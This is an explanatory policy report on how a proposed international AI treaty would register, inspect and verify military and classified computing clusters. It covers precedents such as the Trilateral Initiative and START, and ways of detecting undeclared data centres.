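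An agreement could set a single early deadline for declaring clusters and later deadlines, depending on size, for moving them. Scher and colleagues mention staging the requirement as an alternative. In their example, states would have ten days to bring in data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for those above 10,000. They warn that staging could give states more opportunity to hide chips.

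### A nuclear-weapons laboratory's supercomputer

El Capitan is the most powerful supercomputer in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). It belongs to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a weapons laboratory in California. The computer mainly runs simulations for the programme that certifies the ageing American nuclear stockpile, according to HotHardware's *AMD And HPE Unveil El Capitan, World's Most Powerful Supercomputer*. The United States relies on such simulations instead of nuclear tests.

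The machine's chips are MI300As, made by AMD. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory lists 11,520 nodes, or separate computers, with four chips each. AMD gives the chip's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic as 980.6 trillion FLOP/s, slightly below the 989 trillion that the MIRI draft uses for an H100. The conversion is:

- 11,520 nodes × 4 chips = 46,080 chips
- 980.6 ÷ 989 = 0.99 H100-equivalents per chip
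- 46,080 chips × 0.99 = about 45,700 H100-equivalents
- 45,700 ÷ 16 = about 2,900 times the limit

Other published figures give lower results. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Reference Systems* lists fewer chips (44,544) for the same number of nodes. The laboratory's figure for the whole machine's peak 16-bit speed is about 40% of what AMD's figure implies, and converts to about 18,500 H100-equivalents. The MIRI draft adds up the speeds of the individual chips, so the higher result probably applies. El Capitan would be more than a thousand times over the limit on either figure. Under the memory rule, just three of its nodes would make a covered cluster.

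A rule based on purpose would probably exempt El Capitan, which is mainly used to simulate weapons, but its chips can also train AI models. If they worked as efficiently as the H100s in the table above, they could perform 10^24 FLOP in about six hours and 10^26 in 25 days. A machine built for simulation might be slower in practice, but a rival would still want to know what it was running.

El Capitan, which is at a nuclear-weapons laboratory, would come under monitoring on day 1, when the agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues want international staff at the major data centres from the start to prevent chip smuggling, so foreign personnel might arrive at the laboratory that day. Two smaller machines of the same design, outside the classified facility, would follow. Tuolumne, with 4,608 chips, would be due by day 10, and rzAdams, with 512, by day 100. The laboratory would also have to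 move rzAdams into a larger monitored site, perhaps the one housing Tuolumne.

Under Article V, states should avoid keeping AI chips in the same facility as unrelated computers, so that inspectors have less to check. El Capitan's hardware cannot be fully separated in this way, because each of its MI300A chips combines ordinary processor cores with the graphics cores used for AI. Scher and colleagues say that this separation is not strictly necessary, so the agency could presumably waive it.

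The chips in a new machine would be easier to count before it joined a classified network. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory planned to test the hardware of its El Capitan supercomputer and run at least three unclassified applications on it before certifying it as ready for the classified computing environment, a milestone set for 2025. A treaty could schedule the first count of a future machine's chips for this testing stage, when its memory held no weapons data.

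China's fastest supercomputer, LineShine in Shenzhen, would be a harder case. It overtook El Capitan in 2026 to lead the Top500 list of supercomputers. Tom's Hardware reports that it uses only general-purpose processors, with no separate AI chips. The MIRI draft gives every supercomputer as an example of a covered cluster, but its definition refers only to AI chips. The Chinese government could argue that LineShine's processors are not AI chips. The US government would probably reply that benchmark results suggest the machine is as fast as roughly 8,000 H100s at low-precision arithmetic.

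### How much computing do armed forces own or rent?

El Capitan is small compared with the largest commercial data centres. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the biggest known AI data centres together have the computing power of 15.8 million H100s. El Capitan would add about 0.3% to that total. ITPro also quotes a Top500 estimate that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

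Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.1 million to China, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The other 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. If the count is roughly complete, armed forces outside China can own at most about 3.4 million of these chips, and probably far fewer. These figures do not show how much computing armed forces use, because rented chips would appear under the cloud company's name. A ministry that owned few chips could still use a large number.

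The evidence about individual laboratories is better. Classified machines provide 88% of the total computing speed at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, according to its *LC systems summary*, and El Capitan accounts for nearly all of that. Livermore is a weapons laboratory with an exceptionally large machine, so its figures are weak evidence about an army headquarters or an intelligence agency.

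Article V applies in much the same way whether a ministry owns or rents its chips. A cloud company must register its cluster whoever the customer is, but the register does not have to include customers' names, so a ministry that rents may reveal less through the register than one with its own data centre. But if the cloud company kept a separate building for classified work, that building would be on the register, and other governments could probably guess who used it.

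Renting also gives a ministry less control over inspections. The company's site would have inspectors whether or not the ministry wanted them, and the company might have little reason to ask for special treatment. A ministry with its own site could ask for the less intrusive monitoring that the draft allows for sensitive facilities. Some ministries that now rent chips might therefore buy their own, which would give the agency more military sites to negotiate over.

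### A register of sites is also a list of targets

A defence ministry could object that the register would tell its most likely enemy where all its large computers are, and that consolidation would let that enemy disable them by attacking fewer sites. Even in a war that had nothing to do with AI, a few missiles might destroy much of the ministry's ability to sort intelligence or plan operations.

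Scher and colleagues see this vulnerability as an advantage. If a state tried to build superintelligence before anyone could stop it, other states could more easily find and disable chips concentrated in a few places. A government that expected this would have less reason to try. Scher and colleagues also think states could probably shut down data centres without much collateral damage, so the draft does not require the facilities to be far from cities.

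The objection and the argument for deterrence can both be correct, since chips that are easy to disable after a violation are also easy to destroy in an ordinary war. The added danger from consolidation depends on the size of the cluster. Intelligence services can probably already find data centres of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, according to Scher and colleagues. Livermore publishes El Capitan's chip count and power consumption, so registering the machine would tell an enemy very little. An intelligence agency with 200 H100s in an ordinary office building would lose much more, because their location might still be secret and they would have to move to a larger target. Those 200 chips would need about two months to reach 10^24 FLOP, so concentrating them would also do less for deterrence.

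Deterrence may be least convincing for a site like Livermore, a nuclear-weapons laboratory. The US government might take an attack on the El Capitan supercomputer there for the start of an attack on US nuclear forces. A rival would know this and might not dare to attack. A threat to attack a commercial data centre would be more credible, which is one reason to keep large AI clusters away from weapons laboratories.

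The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar exposure in the 1991 START treaty. Scher and colleagues point to its classified agreement on exchanging coordinates and site diagrams, under which the two governments told each other the locations of all their declared strategic arms. These arms were among the most valuable military targets either country had, so rivals can exchange such information when they think a treaty is worth it.

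The comparison is weaker in other ways. Satellites had already photographed the fixed missile silos, and missile submarines could still hide at sea, so neither country could expect to destroy all of the other's weapons in a first strike. Under the MIRI draft, covered clusters would have to stay at declared sites, and a state would normally need permission to move them. States would have no hidden reserve comparable to the submarines, except the small sets of chips below the limit. However, a nuclear power that lost its AI chips could still retaliate, so the exposure might matter less than it would have for missiles.

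START's exchange of coordinates was also between two governments. Article V sends the register to an international body and provides for sharing information with other member states, which might eventually number more than a hundred. Drafters could make the register more acceptable by classifying the military entries and limiting who may read them, as START did.

States might not have to concentrate their chips permanently. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that could prove roughly where they were by how quickly they answered servers around the world. Such chips might reveal only their general location, which would be less useful for aiming a missile, but they would have to be secure enough that a state could not fake the answers. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that ideal security of this kind, good enough against a state that feared being caught, would take two to five years to develop.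 They think engineers could then add it to existing chips in another one or two years if the agency was already tracking them. Until then, they see destroying the chips as the only feasible alternative to consolidation.

A ministry could spread its clusters over several declared sites. Article V forbids this only if there are too many sites to monitor, but the technical body may tell a state to consolidate further. Only the United States and China could veto such a demand, so other countries' armed forces might have to accept fewer, larger sites than they considered safe.

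## How could a classified facility be inspected without exposing its secrets?

An intelligence agency with 200 H100s can perform 10^22 FLOP in about 14 hours. Under Article IV of the MIRI draft, an American agency that wanted to train a model on classified reports for longer than that would need written approval from a Chinese inspector inside its building. It would also have to give the Coalition Technical Body's staff supervised access to the reports. The agency could log what the staff looked at and stop them from taking copies, but they would remember what they had read. A few intercepted messages might show a rival which of its codes the agency had broken.

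The agency could avoid some of this by training only on unclassified text and then connecting the finished model to its secret files. Connecting the model counts as use and needs no approval. But the agency's chips would still be in a declared facility, and Article VII requires monitoring there even if nobody trains anything.

### Lighter checks for sensitive sites

Article VII requires owners of covered clusters to accept continuous, on-site chip-use verification, which means establishing what kind of work the chips are doing. The methods include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, devices on the chips, repeat runs of work that the operator has declared, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic.

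Under paragraph 5, the technical body may treat sites differently according to how likely they are to be used for AI and how sensitive they are for national security. Sensitive sites might get more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security around visits. Scher and colleagues proposed this with armed forces and intelligence agencies in mind, but inspectors would still have to establish that no dangerous AI work was taking place.

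Scher and colleagues admit that unequal treatment could weaken the agreement if countries thought it unfair. That complaint would have some merit, because the United States and China could use their vetoes to protect their own sites, while a French or Indian ministry would depend on their goodwill. A government planning a forbidden training run would also have a reason to put it wherever inspectors had the least access. A large intelligence data centre full of AI chips is both very sensitive and very likely to be used for AI, so the technical body would have to decide which matters more.

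Timing is a bigger difficulty. Scher and Thiergart think that most technical methods need years of development, but that governments can often make up for this by giving inspectors more physical access. Governments would least want to give that access at a classified site. The lighter checks in paragraph 5 depend on automation that existed only as prototypes and designs in 2026.

Nor does paragraph 5 relax Article IV's rules on approval and access to data, however sensitive the site.

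| Method | What inspectors learn | What might leak | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power measurements | Whether chips are training a model, running one or doing other work | Details of the model, if the recordings are fine enough | Prototypes, some on a single chip |
| Fingerprints of network traffic | Whether the operator's later account matches what crossed the wires | Very little | Design only |
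| Slow links between groups of chips | That the groups cannot easily train one model together | The layout of the site | Probably possible with small changes to existing equipment |
| On-chip mechanisms | Which program a chip is running | Anything on the chip, if the security fails | Not ready for large clusters |
| Re-running declared work | Whether the declarations are accurate | The work itself, if the trusted computer leaks | Needs computers that both governments trust |
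| Shutdown | That the chips are off | Almost nothing | Available now |

### Measuring power

A chip's power use changes with its work. In each step of training, the chip runs the model on some data, calculates how the parameters should change and then updates them. The update is limited mostly by the speed of the memory, so the chip briefly draws noticeably less power. A chip that is only running a model doesn't calculate or make these updates.

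Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A program sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not been trained on. The inspectors would own the probe, so they would not have to rely on the chip's own power readings, which pass through software that the operator controls and could fake.

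Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised training as inference in four ways. They trained the program on three of the disguises and tested it on the fourth, leaving out each one in turn. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three disguises but only 48% to 88% for the other. An extra rule raised that to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, which would add a lot of time to a long run. But the test covered only one chip and four disguises, and a government with its own chip engineers would probably find better ones.

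If inspectors took one recording a day from each of 10,000 chips, the program, at 97% accuracy, would mislabel about 300 recordings a day. They could combine many recordings to reduce the errors, but at a classified site they would ask for more access each time they couldn't resolve an alarm.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a test that looks for the regular rhythm of training steps in a datacentre's power draw and catches most disguised runs within a day. That is fast enough for a run lasting weeks, but a large cluster can reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in hours, so inspectors might find out only after the model existed. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses similar measurements of an H200 to check what an operator has declared.

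Power recordings can themselves expose secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and parameters, and even users' text. An intelligence agency would not want a rival's probe taking ten million readings a second from its computers. However, the program worked almost as well with only one reading in 256, so a deliberately crude sensor could be enough for inspectors and would probably reveal less to a spy.

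### Fingerprinting network traffic

Inspectors could also check what enters and leaves the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that sits on every data line and gives inspectors only hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from data. Any change to the data changes the code, and nobody can work out the data from the code. The design builds on the "digital perimeters" that Harack and colleagues proposed in 2025, which also commit an operator to a record of a cluster's traffic.

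The operator stores the data behind the hashes. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a separate secure computer, which checks it without showing it to the inspectors. If an operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there were in total.

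Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied. Passive splitters in the optical fibre let the operator see exactly what the inspectors receive and confirm that they get only hashes. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device but expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

The design suits a company that sells access to a model over the internet. It stops the results of hidden work from leaving the data centre through the monitored wires, but it doesn't stop the work itself. An intelligence agency might not need to send results out, because its analysts could use a forbidden model inside the building. Inspectors would have to put the device between the chips and the analysts' screens, or add more devices between the chips, an option Cankaya and colleagues are still studying. The agency would also have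 to keep a complete archive of its own secret traffic, which would be valuable to any spy who got into it.

### Slowing the links between chips

Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange gradients, the calculated changes to the parameters. This takes far more network capacity than sending out the text a finished model writes. Scher and Thiergart suggest exploiting this difference. In their example, inspectors would let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but give the group only a slow connection to everything else. The group could serve users but couldn't usefully join a larger training run. Inspectors would need to examine and monitor the cables, but they wouldn't need to see any code.

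The right size for a group of chips depends on the treaty's limit. At 10^15 useful FLOP/s per chip, a group of 128 would take about 25 years to reach 10^26 FLOP by itself, but only three months to reach the 10^24 limit in the MIRI draft. A group of 16 would take two years to reach that lower limit, though a large model might not run well on so few chips.

The method also assumes that training across slow connections will remain inefficient. Researchers are trying to make it more efficient, and Scher and Thiergart consider progress on this one of the main threats to verification. The MIRI draft would restrict such research, but a government could continue it in secret and use the result at a site that inspectors considered safe.

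At a nuclear-weapons laboratory, slow links could ruin the permitted work, because physics simulations also need chips to exchange a lot of data. For these sites, the technical body could instead restrict the precision of the arithmetic, another option in Article VII. Weapons simulations rely heavily on 64-bit numbers, while developers mostly train AI models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. A supercomputer that could do only 64-bit arithmetic would be poorly suited to AI, but somebody would have to enforce the restriction on chips that also support lower precision.

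### Chips that report on themselves

Some recent AI chips offer "confidential computing". They keep code and data in a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot read, and they can certify which program is running there. In principle, an intelligence agency could prove that its chips were running an approved program without revealing the data.

The technology does not yet work at the necessary scale. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), current versions do not support work spread over several AI chips, while the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands. NVIDIA has indicated that a future generation will have broader support.

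It is harder to get both sides to trust the equipment. A Chinese inspector would have to believe a certificate issued by a chip that an American company designed, and the American agency would have to believe that nobody had hidden a way to extract its data. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey which concluded that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture is good enough against a highly capable opponent.

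Engineers could instead attach a separate monitoring processor to each existing chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one version might take less than two years to design and test. Both governments would need to inspect the processor closely, but it could be much simpler than an AI chip.

A defence ministry would also worry about Article VII, which allows on-chip devices that can switch chips off remotely if the Executive Council cannot verify compliance. The Council acts by consensus, so China alone could not lawfully switch off American chips, but a hacker who gained control of the devices could do so without the Council's approval. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) advises caution with any monitoring tool that can also be used for enforcement, and suggests requiring several parties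 to approve each use.

### Re-running a sample of the work

An operator could declare every job its chips perform, and the agency could then repeat parts of some jobs to see whether the results matched. For classified work, these repeats would run on a computer that both governments trusted not to leak. The inspectors would learn whether the declaration was accurate but would not see the data. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order". Small differences in the order of calculations can change a result, so honest operators would sometimes fail a strict comparison.

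Once the agency has confirmed enough of the declarations, it adds up the chip-hours they account for. If too few hours are left over for a forbidden run, the operator has shown that it did not carry one out. The difficulty is how few hours a run of 10^24 FLOP needs. At 10^15 useful FLOP/s, it takes about 278,000 hours on one H100, which is a small part of what a large site has in a year:

| H100s at the site | Chip-hours in a year | Share needed for 10^24 FLOP |
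|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8 million | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 88 million | 0.32% |
| 100,000 | 876 million | 0.03% |

At the largest sites, the accounts of computing use would have to be almost perfect. Power meters could help show how much work the chips had done, but Baker and colleagues warn that small amounts of computing can go undetected within the meters' margin of error.

Baker and colleagues are fairly optimistic about verification. They think states could eventually combine six largely independent approaches: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. But they designed these for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the MIRI draft's limit, so their conclusion gives less support to the MIRI draft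 than to a treaty with a higher limit.

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need the least new technology. But an employee at a classified site might be committing a crime by answering a foreign inspector's questions. The government would first have to say what staff were free to discuss, and it could set those limits in its own interest.

### Turning the chips off

If the technical body concludes that no available method gives enough assurance, Article VII requires the owner to switch the chips off. Inspectors can confirm this with a power meter and learn almost nothing else. Shutdown is the only method on the list that is both ready and safe for secrets, but the owner loses the use of the computers.

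An intelligence agency that translates messages with a few hundred chips might find this painful but bearable. But the US government would almost certainly veto a decision to shut down El Capitan, its nuclear-weapons supercomputer, and the draft would then leave the machine running without adequate verification. A weapons laboratory in a country without a veto would have to comply or break the agreement.

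### The Trilateral Initiative

Nuclear negotiators faced a similar conflict in the 1990s. The United States and Russia had plutonium they no longer needed for weapons, and they wanted to show they had given it up permanently. Some of it was still in weapon parts, whose shape and exact composition were secret. In 1996 the two governments and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to find a way for IAEA inspectors to verify the plutonium.

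There was also a legal reason to keep weapon designs from the inspectors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the nuclear powers to help other countries make weapons. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the initiative throughout its six years, explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that this ban logically extends to giving designs to an international body.

The experts first looked for an instrument that could measure the plutonium but was incapable of revealing anything secret. They found none. So they let a sensitive instrument take its measurements and put an information barrier between it and the inspectors. An information barrier is equipment or a procedure that gives an inspector a yes-or-no answer without showing the secret data behind it. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, lists the three questions the instrument would answer:

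1. Is there plutonium in the container?
2. Is it weapons-grade plutonium?
3. Is there more of it than the minimum agreed for this site?

Detectors would measure gamma rays for the first two questions, because the rays' energies show which forms of plutonium are present. For the third, they would also count neutrons to work out the mass. American and Russian scientists built a prototype, a large box that inspectors could not see into. It showed a green light for yes and a red light for no, and shut down if anyone opened it.

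The experts chose to have inspectors confirm only that a container held enough weapons-grade plutonium, without being told what the plutonium had been part of. They had considered having inspectors verify that an object was a warhead or a part of one, but decided that this posed far greater security problems.

### Why nobody used it

The Trilateral Initiative ended in September 2002 without any inspections. *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea, 2001) records that the 2000 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty called on the three parties to "complete and implement" it. By late 2001 they were close to a model agreement. But the new Bush administration did not support the disarmament programme that included the initiative, and the Putin government was less interested in it than its predecessor had been. A separate American-Russian agreement on plutonium had also drawn political attention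 away. The governments declared the project a success and left its use to later agreements, but they never made those agreements.

The technical work was not quite finished either, although the working group's final report found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out verification. Mayhew gives more weight to whether both the IAEA and the host country could trust the equipment. If the IAEA supplied it, the host would want to examine it by secret methods, and the IAEA could then not be sure that the host had left it unaltered. The three parties agreed to design, build and test the equipment together, but they ran out of time. American and Russian laboratories continued the work on their own and demonstrated the prototype in 2009, which satisfied Russian security officials. The IAEA would still have had to check it independently.

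The initiative probably ended more for political reasons than technical ones. That is mildly encouraging for AI, but it also means the method has never been tested against a government that was trying to cheat.

An AI version could work in much the same way. A sealed device would analyse the power signals from a classified cluster and show a green light if it found no large-scale training, with a FLOP threshold in place of the agreed minimum of plutonium. But an operator can rewrite a program to alter a chip's power use, while the owner of plutonium cannot change the gamma rays it gives off. Inspectors would also have to monitor chips all the time, rather than measure a container once and seal it. Finally, the device would have to confirm that large-scale training was absent, which is harder than confirming that plutonium is present when the owner controls everything else in the building.

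Monitoring computing power also requires a different level of precision from monitoring plutonium. The Trilateral working group planned its sampling on the assumption that a loss of about 1% of the monitored plutonium could matter strategically. At a data centre with 10,000 H100s, 1% of the year's chip-hours would be enough for three training runs of 10^24 FLOP.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) say in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that creating a computing system every country would trust with such measurements is an unprecedented technical and diplomatic challenge. Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and are otherwise sympathetic to arms control for AI.

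### Inspectors at missile bases

Other treaties put inspectors from rival states on military sites. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and the two looked identical from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart without opening them, using a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. At certain missile factories, inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving the site and X-ray some of them, but could not enter the factories.

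Under the START treaty, signed in 1991 and in force from 1994, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases for missiles, submarines and bombers. Scher and colleagues count hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years. To check that a missile carried no more warheads than declared, the inspectors looked at its front end while covers hid the details of the warheads. This let them count the warheads without learning how they worked or where the missile was aimed.

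START also shows that governments will sometimes hand over sensitive data directly. Each country had to share almost all the measurements that its missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment needed to play back the recordings. The data revealed a good deal about a missile's performance, but both governments judged that they gained more from seeing the other side's data than they lost by sharing their own. An intelligence agency is less likely to reach that conclusion about intercepted messages, because a source can become worthless once the target learns of it.

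Base visits are a limited precedent for Article VII because they were occasional, whereas the MIRI draft provides for continuous monitoring. They also depended on political relations. Inspections under New START, a later treaty, stopped in 2020 and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

### What inspectors can find out without reading the data

Inspectors can, in principle, tell whether a facility is running large-scale training without reading any classified documents. Power signals show whether the chips are training, and the number of chips and how long they ran set an upper limit on the total FLOP. These methods are not yet reliable against a determined government, but better sensors and more testing could improve them.

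Inspectors cannot use sensors to distinguish military from civilian training, because both use the same arithmetic. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could instead limit specialised military models through rules on their training data, for example on the use of weapons data. A trusted computer could search a secret dataset and give inspectors a yes-or-no answer. But the computer would need access to the whole dataset, and the two governments would have to agree on what counted as weapons data, which might require revealing some of their own. Even a correct answer would cover only the data, and a government could find a military use for the model later. Baker and colleagues also note that small models may be enough for many narrow military tasks.

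A rule that applies regardless of a training run's purpose is better suited to classified sites. Under the MIRI draft, any run above 10^24 FLOP is a violation unless the technical body has specifically authorised it, so inspectors can establish a violation without seeing the data. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, inspectors must look much deeper, because they have to judge whether the run is acceptable.

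Drafters could reduce that intrusion by extending the lighter checks of Article VII to Article IV. For a classified run, a trusted computer could check the training code against the approved list and confirm the size of the dataset, showing the Chinese inspector only the result. The technical body would then know less about what the model could do. It could ask to test the finished model through a similar arrangement, or set a lower computing limit for runs whose data it could not see.

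## How would an undeclared military data centre be found?

Power sensors and network taps work only at sites that inspectors know about. Suppose a defence ministry registers most of its chips but leaves out 1,000 H100s in a building on a military base. A rival government could look for them through sales records, satellite images, electricity data and people who know about the site.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI treaty into three tasks: monitoring declared chips, tracking newly made ones and finding hidden ones. As the compute limit falls, finding hidden chips becomes harder faster than the other two tasks do, because inspectors have to search for smaller buildings, which are far more numerous and harder to tell apart.

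### Following the chips

Scher and colleagues would collect several years of sales records from chip makers, server manufacturers and distributors, and compare them with what owners have declared. They think even classified programmes probably bought their chips through a traceable channel at some point. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) adds customs data, which governments can use to follow key components across borders.

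These records cover most chips, but of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in Epoch AI's count, 4.5 million have no named owner, including those it attributes only to China as a whole. These chips aren't necessarily hidden. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* places a significant minority of computing power under "Other" because no complete breakdown of owners exists. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

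A million H100s in one place would draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, so hiding them as a single cluster is hardly plausible. But they could be split among a thousand sites like the ministry's.

Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the 20.2 million chips, or about 3 million. Its researchers looked for big sites they could confirm from public sources, so a government that searched harder would find more. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that the many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power.

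American investigators would probably have most trouble with China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken NVIDIA as the leading source of AI computing power there, at least on paper, and the US government cannot order Huawei to disclose its sales records. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into the country. The MIRI draft would let inspectors check samples of sales data, but smuggled chips would not appear in the official records of the final buyer.

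Once in effect, the agreement would make the search easier in one way, because Article VI requires monitoring of every new AI chip from the factory until it is installed in a declared facility. This looks feasible because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. If the tracking worked, a government could hide only chips it already had, and AI chips typically stay in use for a few years. But the remaining chips might become more dangerous. If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, the ministry's 1,000 chips could do after two years what takes 9,000 today.

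### Looking for the building

Satellites can photograph the equipment that powers and cools a data centre, though not the chips inside. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit of reliable detection at about 10 MW, roughly the power draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size needs large cooling towers or chillers but fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them stands out. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 has no distinctive features visible from outside.

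The 10 MW figure rests on one open study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. The largest of those four drew 3.2 MW, so the test doesn't show where between 3.2 and 10 MW recognition starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that the figure is not a lower bound, since intelligence agencies may have better images and methods than the public. The figure also applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site. They say that hidden sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

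The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* deals mainly with sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may lack clear visual signs. At that scale, a series of images can show a site growing over months or years. The study compared images of two data centres, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, with announcements about them, which did not always match activity on the ground. Images could therefore help an agency check declarations as well as find undeclared sites. But the layout of data centres varies a lot. For example, electrical substations stand in the open at many American sites but are sometimes indoors in the Emirates.

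Electricity records offer another clue, because a data centre draws a lot of power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, which is probably an undercount. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants have a similarly steady demand, as do cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has identified 137 on its own territory. Analysts can narrow the list to buildings that look suspicious in both the images and the electricity data. But they need the power company's records, and a government that runs a secret site is unlikely to hand over accurate ones.

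The amount of computing power a site can run within the 10 MW limit also grows every year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' performance per watt increases by a factor of about 1.6 each year. After three years at that rate, a site drawing 10 MW could hold about 41,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. This is one reason the MIRI draft would restrict research on more efficient AI chips.

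### How quickly could a hidden site break the limit?

The table shows how long a site needs to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP and how visible the site is. The times again assume 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, and the last column assumes that no one tries to hide the site.

| H100-equivalents | Power draw | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Visibility to satellites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
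| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | Under 3 hours | 12 days | High |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | 1.2 days | 117 days | High in the one open study |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | 12 days | 3.2 years | Poor |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | 117 days | 32 years | No distinctive sign |

The ministry's 1,000 chips could therefore exceed the Strict Threshold in less than two weeks, at a site that satellites would probably miss. The chips could reach the lower limit for post-training, 10^23 FLOP, in little more than a day. If the ministry had ten times as many chips, its rival would have a good chance of seeing the building but almost no time to respond once training began.

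The same site would be much less of a threat to a treaty with a higher limit. It would need more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP, and satellites would have a good chance of finding any site large enough to do so within a few months. The strict limit in the MIRI draft leaves a wider safety margin in case training methods improve, but it makes secret violations harder to detect.

But a rival could also find the data centre before or after the training run. The ministry may need many months to buy the chips, equip the building and recruit staff, and the site violates the duty to register chips even when it is idle. To establish a violation, the rival doesn't have to catch the run in progress or prove that the chips did any training.

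A state-run site is still the hardest to find, because the authorities that would search for a company's hidden chips may be protecting the defence ministry's. A rival state then has to rely on satellites, whatever it can learn about chip sales, and people willing to talk.

### The people who know

Building and running a data centre involves researchers, electricians, cooling technicians and equipment suppliers. International inspectors could interview some of them, and intelligence services could recruit others. Scher and Thiergart think this kind of evidence could be ready within a year.

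Researchers disagree about how well whistleblowers and interviews would work. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for international checks on sites of every size down to 16 H100-equivalents, but say that interviews cannot be relied on. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective either would be. The success of a whistleblower programme depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are, and interviews also depend on whether those people can lie convincingly.

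The chance that someone reports a site depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance of reporting it in any one year, independently of the others. With 500 people, the chance of at least one report within a year is over 99%. With 50 people it is about 40%, rising to about 92% over five years. The 1% is invented for illustration, and a government would choose people it trusted. But a site with a hundred chips might need only a handful of staff, so the high rating for small sites seems optimistic, at least in the short term.

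### Who can order an inspection?

Sales records, images and informants can all make a government suspicious, but they seldom settle the matter. Someone has to go inside, where, as Scher and colleagues note, server racks and cooling equipment make a large data centre obvious. Article X of the MIRI draft provides for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a site suspected of a violation:

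1. A member state asks for an inspection, or the technical body's analysis leads the Executive Council to propose one.
2. The Council considers the evidence. It may ask for more information, approve the inspection or take no action. Approval requires consensus.
3. The state where the site is located must give access within 24 hours of the Council's decision. Meanwhile, officials from another member may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.
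4. Inspectors approved by both the accusing state and the inspected state enter the site. They may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement.

Inspectors can carry out no more than 20 such inspections a year on any member's territory, unless the Council changes the number by consensus. This limit protects states from harassment, but it leaves inspectors too few visits to search for sites. If American analysts listed 200 suspicious buildings in China, inspecting them all would take ten years. Scher and colleagues also suggest visiting every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a data centre. Article X leaves open whether those visits would count towards the 20.

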